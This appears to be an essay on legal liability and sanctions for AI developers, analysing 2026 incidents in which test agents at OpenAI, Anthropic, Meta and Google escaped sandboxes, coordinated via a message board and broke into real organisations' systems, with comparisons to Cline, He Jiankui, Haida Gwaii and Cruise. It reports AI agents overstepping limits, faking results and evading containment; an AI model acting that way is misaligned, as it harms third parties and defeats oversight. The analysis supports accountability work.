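According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But one team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had traced it again on June 27. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting online. American courts have not settled whether a company counts as knowing whatever one of its teams knows.

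The leading case for combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank did not report these withdrawals, although the law required it to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a second knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeal court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among departments and should not escape liability by doing so.

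On this approach, OpenAI's position looks worse than that of anyone who worked there. The May team knew that agents could get online, the June responders knew that agents were using a shared message board, and the July responders knew that agents had taken control of a service. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had good reason to keep the tests switched off.

But combining what different employees knew does not show that any one of them saw the danger. Even in the bank's case, prosecutors also had to prove that the bank had broken the law wilfully, and they relied on evidence that it was indifferent to its duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeal court refused to let a jury find that a company had guilty knowledge by combining pieces of information that were innocent on their own. Collective knowledge therefore fits the Restatement's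 test of recklessness better than the *Model Penal Code*'s, because under the Restatement knowing the facts can be enough.

Treating anything an employee knew as the company's knowledge can also be unfair, because in a company with thousands of employees, someone will nearly always have known whatever later proved important. But if only the leaders' knowledge counts, they have a reason to discourage bad news. According to the *New York Times*, OpenAI executives brushed aside warnings, which are relevant here if any of them concerned these tests.

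A rule can avoid much of this argument by requiring escalation. For example, staff who see a system reach the internet without permission might have 24 hours to tell a named executive, who must then decide in writing whether the work continues. If the executive got the message, at least one person knew about the incident. If not, the company has broken a simple duty, and nobody needs to combine what its employees knew.

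### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

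Suppose that pausing a set of tests to make them safe would cost a developer $5 million and remove a 2% chance of $1 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is $20 million, four times the cost of the pause, so the developer has a duty to pause. The expected harm would equal the cost of the pause if the chance of harm were 0.5%.

Warnings change *P*. If the chance of a disaster had seemed to be 0.1% before anything odd happened, the expected harm would have been $1 million and the developer could reasonably have carried on. A decision to continue that was careful in April can be negligent by July if there have been warnings since, even though the test and the cost of pausing it are the same.

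OpenAI's partial fixes matter because repairs also change *P*. If repairs cut the 2% to 0.2%, the remaining expected harm is $2 million, and the developer no longer has to make the $5 million pause. If they only halve it, the expected harm is $10 million, and the developer still has to pause. So a developer needs to show why it thought its repairs were good enough, not just that it made some. For instance, it could show that it had spent a day attacking the rebuilt system and failed to get out.

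A full pause is seldom the only possible precaution, so an investigator should also estimate the cost of cheaper ones. OpenAI already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says that the version it used by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates what the software could have done at the time, because OpenAI had since improved it using what it learned from the incident. Still, if monitoring the tests would have cost $500,000 and had a 50% chance of preventing the disaster in the example, it would have reduced expected harm by $10 million, or 20 times its cost. Failing to take a precaution that cheap starts to meet the Restatement's second condition for recklessness, which failing to take the $5 million pause might not.

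The result is only as accurate as the estimate of *P*, and a company in court will give a low one. A developer's estimates are more believable if it wrote them down before the test. The formula also counts a dollar of harm to a stranger the same as a dollar saved by the developer, although only the developer chose the risk. For harm to third parties, the result is therefore better treated as the minimum care a developer owes.

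### The case for carrying on

OpenAI's strongest argument is that the agents escaped through a flaw in another company's software that nobody knew existed. Abungu (2026) expects AI developers to argue in negligence cases that they took reasonable care and could not have imagined the outcome. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, courts tend to ask more broadly whether reasonable people would have anticipated that *kind* of risk and taken proportionate steps against it.

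OpenAI is in a weaker position on that question. It could not have known about the particular flaw, but it was testing how well a model it knew to be highly capable could attack software, with the safeguards off. It also had a public example to learn from. In April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had got out of a restricted test environment and onto the internet, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Researchers had told that model to try to escape, so the incident was a warning about ability more than about what agents would do unasked. OpenAI's own observation in May provided the warning about unasked behavior.

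Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI was an ordinary firm that cut corners, and that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", not because they were too clever to contain. The technical report, published four weeks later, does not quite support the claim about the open door, since there was an unknown flaw. It gives more support to the charge of cutting corners, because it disclosed the May observation and the June alert.

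The safety purpose of the tests counts in OpenAI's favour. A developer that never measured its models' hacking ability would release them without knowing how well they could hack, and testing with the safeguards on would have shown only how good the safeguards were. This justifies running the tests with the safeguards off at some point, but it does not explain why they had to restart on July 7, or why nobody could monitor them, since monitoring would not have lowered the scores. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, so no launch depended on its results. Such results do help OpenAI prepare safeguards for later models, but they would have been just as useful a fortnight later.

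The company's critics tend to give too little weight to the argument that conduct looks more reckless in hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. A second group received the same information but was also told that a flood had since happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not paying. Warning people about hindsight made almost no difference.

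Everyone who now reads the June 27 alert knows what happened two weeks later, which can bias their judgment. An investigator could reduce this bias by giving security engineers at other companies the file as it stood on July 7, with the names removed, and asking whether they would restart. That would be difficult for an incident this famous, but practical for the many that never make the news.

### Industry custom

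Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not been monitoring their tests in real time. OpenAI could argue in its defence that, if no leading developer monitored such tests, it was no more careless than the rest of its industry.

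American courts have long refused to accept that as a complete answer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), mentioned earlier, tugs without working radios were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. With working radios, the crews would have heard the forecast in time to take shelter. Hand, who also decided this case, accepted that common practice is often a fair measure of care, but wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

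If common practice set the legal standard, an industry could lower its duties by being careless together. This matters especially in AI, where a handful of companies make up the industry and their employees move between them.

Industry custom still matters for recklessness. The *Model Penal Code* requires a *gross* deviation, and conduct is harder to call gross if every competitor did the same. A developer might therefore defeat a charge of recklessness with evidence about its rivals, even if the same evidence failed to defeat a negligence claim.

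That evidence helps OpenAI less because its own practice was better than the custom. It was already monitoring many of its major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. Unlike Hand's tug owners, who could say they had never used radios, OpenAI had monitoring tools, thought them worth using elsewhere, and left them off for a test of hacking ability.

In an August letter, a group of state attorneys general accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct", which could mean either carelessness or recklessness. The public evidence supports a good case for negligence, mainly because OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise and still did not monitor them. There is a respectable argument for recklessness under the Restatement, since the danger should have been obvious to anyone who knew the facts and monitoring would have been a small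 burden. Under the *Model Penal Code* and *R v G*, the answer depends on what individual people realised. OpenAI's published account does not settle that, but the June 27 notes and the approval for the restart might show it.

Outsiders without those records can still try to prove negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), gives the example of a driverless car running a red light, from which a court could infer fault without seeing the car's data. Ramakrishnan would let a negligence claim go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. Breaking into a company's servers would surely qualify. Neither approach works for recklessness, because a system's behavior alone doesn't show what its engineers knew.

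### The intrusions at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. That day it found signs that models had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By July 24, it had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It told Irregular, the testing partner involved, and tried to reach the three victims on July 27, then published an account on July 30. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

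Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before stopping.

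The evidence about what each company knew is more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Anthropic says that nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and no public evidence suggests that anyone had ignored a warning, which makes recklessness less likely.

Anthropic arguably did worse than OpenAI on precautions. OpenAI's agents needed an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's needed only a connection that somebody could have tested in minutes. If a proper check would have cost $2,000 and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million intrusion, the expected harm would have been $10,000, so Anthropic would have had a duty to check even though the risk was fairly small. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

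Anthropic had evidence of the intrusions in its own records. It later reported that each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person checking once a day could have caught some of them. In all four runs involving the company database, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. The company held a record of it for about seven months before finding it in August, and no one had read that record in the meantime.

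The collective knowledge doctrine probably does not cover that record, because it adds up what employees know, and no employee knew what the record showed. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if someone suspected the truth and chose not to look. A company that stores its logs unread is therefore less likely to be found reckless than one that reads them and reacts badly. Legislators can correct this by requiring developers to review the records of dangerous tests within a few days.

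In a later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and it described some of their behaviour as "recklessness". The models' behaviour does not make Anthropic reckless in the legal sense, which depends on what its people knew, but those people now know more about how such models behave when a test goes wrong.

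Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. The cause was again a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Osmonbekov reports that Irregular was again the testing company. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's real-time detection and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

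The most important fact to establish about Meta is the date of the test. If the test took place before July 21, Meta would be in much the same position as Anthropic. If it took place after that, Meta would have known that a rival's agents had escaped from a similar test, and after July 30 it would also have known that Irregular's test environments could have open connections. Running the test without checking would look worse after each of these dates, even if the error were the same.

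A company's conduct after an incident is weaker evidence, but still worth collecting. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), Google knew in July that its models had broken into three real systems, but said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September. Google explained its silence by saying that the models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they determined that the targets were real. The silence does not prove that anyone was reckless in July, but it did deprive other developers of a warning.

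It is becoming harder for developers to plead ignorance. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer that now gives a capable model a hacking test without checking the connection or monitoring the run can hardly say that it never thought of the danger, so a lapse that was probably negligent in April 2026 could be reckless today.

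## Choosing a sanction and setting its size

Proving that a developer was reckless achieves little if the developer still profits from the recklessness. A company that gains $50 million by skipping a safety review and then pays a $1 million fine is still $49 million better off, so it has a financial reason to skip the next review.

The usual starting point for setting penalties is *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay by the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from using their time and money in other ways. To deter a company that cares only about its average profit, the penalty must therefore exceed the gain from the violation divided by the chance of having to pay. If the gain is $50 million and the chance is 10%, the penalty must be above $500 million.

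A fixed penalty deters only gains smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. California's AI transparency law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a developer has a 10% chance of paying, that maximum deters only gains below $100,000.

| Chance of paying | Penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain | Gains that a $1 million cap deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Above $500 million | Below $100,000 |
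| 25% | Above $200 million | Below $250,000 |
| 50% | Above $100 million | Below $500,000 |
| 100% | Above $50 million | Below $1 million |

A company is less likely to pay a penalty than to be caught, because someone must also prove the violation and impose the penalty. If discovery, proof and imposition each have a 50% chance of success, the company pays about one time in eight. Delay also weakens the penalty. For a company that expects to earn 15% a year on its money, a fine due in five years costs about half as much as the same fine due today.

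A government can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by punishing them more heavily. Heavier fines look cheaper, since investigators need salaries and a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to collect. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too severe, which lowers the chance that an offender pays. He also showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the penalty. Founders of technology companies may well enjoy risk, and if so, better inspection would deter them more than a bigger fine.

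Becker's ideal fine depends on the harm to others rather than the offender's gain, and it rises as conviction becomes less likely. If skipping the review caused $200 million of expected harm and the company had a 10% chance of paying, the fine would be $2 billion instead of $500 million. A fine based on harm makes the company treat other people's losses as its own, but still lets it go ahead when the benefit exceeds the harm. However, the harm from a dangerous AI release is hard to estimate, whereas the gain may appear in the company's sales forecast. A rule-maker can use the gain to set a minimum fine and increase it when there is good evidence of harm.

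### Where the arithmetic fails

Some developers cannot pay, and raising a fine above the value of everything a company owns does not increase its expected loss. Becker accepted that when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, fines are not enough and governments also need prison or other punishments.

Large penalties can also discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a rule that carries a $500 million fine. It will certainly pay if it reports the violation, but has a 10% chance of paying if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet therefore saves it $450 million on average.

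A lower fine for developers that report their own violations can fix this if the legislator chooses both fines carefully. Suppose the fine is $600 million for a violation the developer hid and $55 million for one it reported promptly. Hiding now has an expected cost of $60 million, so reporting is cheaper, but both cost more than the $50 million gain. If the fine for reported violations were only $30 million, developers could break the rule, report it and still profit. An accident that brought the developer no gain can carry a much smaller penalty, or none, if the developer reports it on time.

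A fine on the company may barely affect the person who makes the decision. For example, a manager might own 0.1% of the company and expect a $2 million bonus for releasing on schedule. A $500 million fine would reduce the value of the manager's shares by about $500,000, so a 10% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $50,000. Making the bonus repayable after a serious violation would deter this manager more than doubling the fine.

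The rule also assumes that developers know they are breaking a rule and want money. A sincere optimist, as in the unilateralist's curse, may expect no harm and therefore no penalty, and some scientists care more about being first than about getting rich.

### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose choosing a sanction according to how the company responds to the regulator. Their pyramid has persuasion at its wide base, where regulators do most of their work, and rises through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of the company's licence to permanent revocation. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to fix the problem, and moves back down once it cooperates.

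One reason to start with persuasion is that many companies will comply if someone explains the problem, while punishing them first breeds resentment and concealment. Persuasion is also cheap, which leaves more money for pursuing companies that resist. But it works on less willing companies only because they know harsher sanctions can follow. A regulator that can only send letters is easy to ignore, and so is one that can only close a company, because everyone knows it will not do that over a late report.

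The approach uses information that Becker's calculation leaves out, namely whether a company closes a dangerous connection when told to. A regulator can observe this, but it rarely knows the company's expected gain.

Ayres and Braithwaite's method suits repeated, fairly small violations, such as those in a mine or a nursing home, where a regulator can return next month. It is too slow for a laboratory about to run a test that could wipe a hospital's records, because the test might do irreversible damage before the regulator has sent a warning letter. For dangers of that size, the regulator needs to suspend the activity first and determine blame afterwards. A short suspension is severe, but the regulator can lift it the next day if the alarm was false.

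### Martin Cline and federal grants

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting working genes into patients' cells. His team applied to the university's review committee in May 1979, and four outside experts all judged the experiment premature. In July 1980, while the application was still undecided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The committee rejected the application the day after the Italian treatment.

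According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, both patients had agreed to a treatment that Cline told them would not insert recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), but he used recombinant DNA anyway. Nobody had tested the same procedure in animals, and it included irradiating the patients' bone marrow.

Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer. A bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, telephoned Cline, who denied the rumours. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. UCLA then asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980).

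Cline later resigned the post. In May 1981 NIH found that Cline had broken its rules on human experiments, the first documented case, and its rules on recombinant DNA. NIH ended several of Cline's grants early. For three years Cline had to attach the investigators' report to any application for NIH money, for research on people or for work with recombinant DNA.

This punishment fell on Cline, the person who had made the decision. It was near the middle of the pyramid, since he could still do research but every reviewer would know what had happened. Nobody can say whether it was larger than the gain divided by the chance of detection, because the gain, credit for a medical first, cannot be measured.

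NIH had this power only because Cline needed its money. Cook-Deegan describes how federal limits on funding for in vitro fertilisation research pushed the work into private centres, where the government could neither control nor monitor it. An AI company with private investors is in much the same position as those centres.

Both patients lived for more than a decade, thanks to other treatments. The field also gained a proper route to permission when an NIH committee wrote detailed guidance for gene therapy proposals. The committee had considered 149 proposals by the end of 1996. This route probably did as much as Cline's punishment to keep later researchers within the rules, because they no longer had to choose between waiting indefinitely and going abroad. But some researchers were still careless. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania,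 and US regulators found that the researchers had failed to report earlier patients' side effects properly.

### He Jiankui and prison

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited the DNA of human embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. The project began secretly in June 2016, according to official findings quoted in *Making sense of it all*. From March 2017 the team recruited eight couples using forged ethics papers and sent other people to take blood tests in the couples' place. Two women gave birth to three babies.

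The public learned of He Jiankui's project in November 2018, about 29 months after it began, when a journalist found records of it and he announced the birth of twins. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). One colleague received two years in prison and another a suspended sentence of 18 months. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that the trial was secret and that the punishment included a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

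The court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence. Chinese guidelines prohibited editing embryos for reproduction, but the criminal law had no offence for it. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* gives maximum sentences of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France for similar conduct. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes how China then covered research on human embryos in its 2020 Civil Code and amended its criminal law from March 2021.

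Detection was almost certain in this case because He Jiankui wanted the world to know what he had done. Becker's rule would therefore call for only a modest penalty, but the rule depends on what offenders expect, and he seems to have expected admiration. A prison sentence that no statute clearly provided for could not have done much to deter him.

Prison and the ban stopped He Jiankui's work but did not change his aims. Taipei Times (2023) reported that he left prison in 2022 and by mid-2023 was proposing to edit embryos again, this time against Alzheimer's disease. WIRED's *Baby Maker* describes an independent laboratory in south Beijing. According to the summary in Slashdot's *He Went To Prison for Gene-Editing Babies*, he told the magazine that private donors had given $7 million and that human trials would take place in South Africa. If the figure is right, he has raised about sixteen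 times as much money through his notoriety as the court took from him.

The sentence does not seem to have made Chinese gene-editing researchers reliably open either. After a child died in a gene-editing study, authorities in Shanghai fired two researchers in November 2026 and barred them from government science projects for five years (The Straits Times, *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*, 2026). Investigators found that the team had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in primates and had left the death out of a paper published in February. The study aimed to treat a living child and had its hospital's approval, so it did not repeat He Jiankui's offence. But it also involved concealment, which journalists were again the first to report.

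### The iron dumping off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate from a ship into the Pacific, about 200 nautical miles west of the Haida Gwaii islands in Canada. It wanted the iron to feed plankton, which would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, and it hoped to sell carbon credits. The village of Old Massett had put about C$2.5 million into the project. But the village's support did not amount to consent from everyone who fishes the North Pacific, and the Council of the Haida Nation, which represents the Haida people as a whole, distanced itself from the experiment.

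*The Guardian* first reported the project in October, after satellite images had shown a plankton bloom of up to 10,000 square kilometres. Canada's environment minister called the project "rogue science". Enforcement officers searched the company's Vancouver offices in March 2013, but Canada appears never to have prosecuted anyone.

The difficulty was the legal meaning of dumping. Under the London Protocol, the main treaty on dumping waste at sea, placing something in the ocean for a purpose other than "mere disposal" is not dumping, provided it is not contrary to the treaty's aims. Canadian law has a similar exception. The company could argue that it had put the iron in the sea to feed fish, not to get rid of it. In 2008 the treaty's members had agreed that ocean fertilisation should not go ahead unless it was legitimate scientific research, but their resolution was not binding.

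Under Becker's rule, the size of a penalty hardly matters when the chance of paying it is close to zero. The pyramid also fails here. Canadian officials had reportedly told the company about the permit rules before the ship sailed, but that kind of persuasion is weak when neither side is sure the regulator can do anything more.

The treaty's members adopted a binding amendment on ocean fertilisation in October 2013. Two-thirds of them must accept it before it takes effect, but a decade later only a handful had done so.

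The company parted with Russ George, the businessman behind the experiment, in 2013. That year Alaska had a record catch of pink salmon, and supporters credited the iron. Salmon numbers vary so much from year to year that one release, with no comparable untreated area, could not show whether they were right. In 2017 *Nature* reported that a company with links to the Haida project was planning an iron release off Chile, but was asking the Chilean government for permits first.

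### Cruise and its permit

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath, and then pulled to the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees did not tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, about the dragging. They tried to play a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the important part from showing. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day, but its written report omitted the dragging, as did another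 report ten days after the crash.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licensed Cruise to carry passengers, asked for video on October 5 and received it on October 19. California's motor vehicle department complained separately that Cruise had not shown it the full video at their first meeting. Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, citing the danger to the public and the missing information.

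Cruise published a blog post that day about "proactively sharing information", which the commission later considered misleading, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November.

The fines came much later.

| Date | Authority | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
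| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 |

The California Public Utilities Commission issued a ruling asking Cruise to explain why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days of silence. This was the maximum available, Claims Journal (2024) reported, and Cruise, which had first offered $75,000, eventually agreed to pay it. Its passenger permit still remained suspended, according to NBC Bay Area. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) reports the NHTSA fine.

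The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. If Cruise had a 50% chance of being caught, the fines could deter concealment only if it was worth less than about $1.06 million to the company. Keeping its cars on the road was worth far more to Cruise, a business into which General Motors put over $10 billion. The suspension was the sanction that mattered, because it stopped the activity and Cruise could not treat it as a running cost.

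Federal prosecutors used something close to the graduated approach. They agreed to hold off prosecuting Cruise for three years if it paid the fine, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually, but they could prosecute if it failed to do so. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California said it considered Cruise's cooperation, including an internal investigation that the company made public, and the departure of the employees responsible. The agreement rewarded candour, though only after the government had opened an investigation.

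In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension surely made the business harder to save, but the business might have failed anyway.

### Speed, detection and later conduct

| Case | Time until the public knew | How the facts came out | Main sanction | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 3 months | Colleagues' rumours, then a newspaper | Lost grants and post | No known repeat |
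| He Jiankui | 29 months from the start of the project | A journalist and the scientist | Prison and a lifetime ban | Plans to edit embryos again |
| Haida Gwaii | 3 months | A newspaper | None | A linked company sought permits in Chile |
| Cruise | 22 days | Video that Cruise gave to regulators | Suspended permits | Business closed |

Cruise's regulators acted fastest because the company already needed their permission to operate, so they could take its cars off the road without proving a crime or persuading a jury. In the other cases, Cline had asked UCLA for permission but did not wait for the answer, He Jiankui's team forged its ethics papers, and the company off Haida Gwaii could argue that it needed no permit. A regulator can take away a licence only if the law requires one, and most AI developers need no licence to train or release a model.

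Rumours, reporters and the offenders' own disclosures exposed the four projects, rather than routine inspections. Two of the projects also left evidence that was hard to hide for long, namely children and a plankton bloom visible from space. A developer that tests a dangerous system internally leaves no such evidence unless something escapes. Its chance of getting caught could therefore be much lower, so Becker's rule could require a much higher penalty.

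Offenders' later conduct is harder to interpret because it depends on more than the sanction. Cline apparently never repeated the offence after losing some grants, while He Jiankui is planning new experiments after three years in prison. The two scientists had different characters, worked under different governments and wanted different things, so the comparison does not show that lost grants deter better than prison. Cruise did not reoffend partly because its business had ended.

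The cases are even weaker evidence of how punishment affects everyone else in these fields. If scandals of this kind happened about once a decade on average, whatever the punishment, there would still be a 37% chance of ten years passing without another after any one of them, and observers could easily credit the sanction.

They are also a biased sample, because they exclude violations that nobody discovered. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. A reporter at *Science* exposed the breach that September, the researchers called it a misunderstanding, and official investigators took no further action. Almost two decades later, a federal judge in a patent dispute found that the researchers had carried on after learning that they lacked approval (Cook-Deegan reprints the ruling).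 Without that lawsuit, the episode would have stayed on record as an honest mistake. A legislator who estimates the chance of detection from famous cases will probably overestimate it, and so set the penalty too low.

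## Fines, legal duties and orders to stop

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. None of these laws requires a developer to get a permit like Cruise's before it trains or releases a model. The European Union's AI Act requires more than the state laws and carries much larger fines.

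None of the three state laws makes reckless development an offence. They penalize missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and broken commitments. A developer could therefore expose strangers to a grave risk without breaking any of these laws, if its own framework allowed that risk and it met the disclosure and reporting requirements.

### State and European law

The state laws are *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

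Only California's law is in force so far. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois delays its rules on frameworks and audits for another year.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
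| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve serious harm | The same | The same | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
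| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Can officials stop an unsafe model? | Not under SB 53 | Not under the RAISE Act | Not under this Act | Yes |

In the state laws, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models. A definition based on the amount of computing can also miss a smaller model that is very good at hacking. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's regulator can write detailed rules itself, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*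 (2026) points out, so it should be able to respond faster.

Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. A start-up that had raised $2 billion but sold nothing could therefore train a frontier model and hide an incident without owing a fine under any of them.

All three laws let the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This improves on voluntary promises, which a company could break without legal penalty. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. It argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company can also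 replace a promise it regrets, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

The fines may encourage companies to write vague promises, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop a run within 30 minutes.

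John Bailey defends the states' approach in the conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing today's safety tests into a statute, but a statute can still set a general minimum standard. New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that required reasonable safeguards and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended Act omits that prohibition. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

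Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but cannot have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

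These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed the framework it wrote for itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the agency that receives the statement does not assess whether the model is safe. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. A full year of not filing would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

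California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. According to Mission Local, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it that September.

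The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements of the kind that the state laws lack. Its strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, and they could not meet those duties with a framework that contained no commitments.

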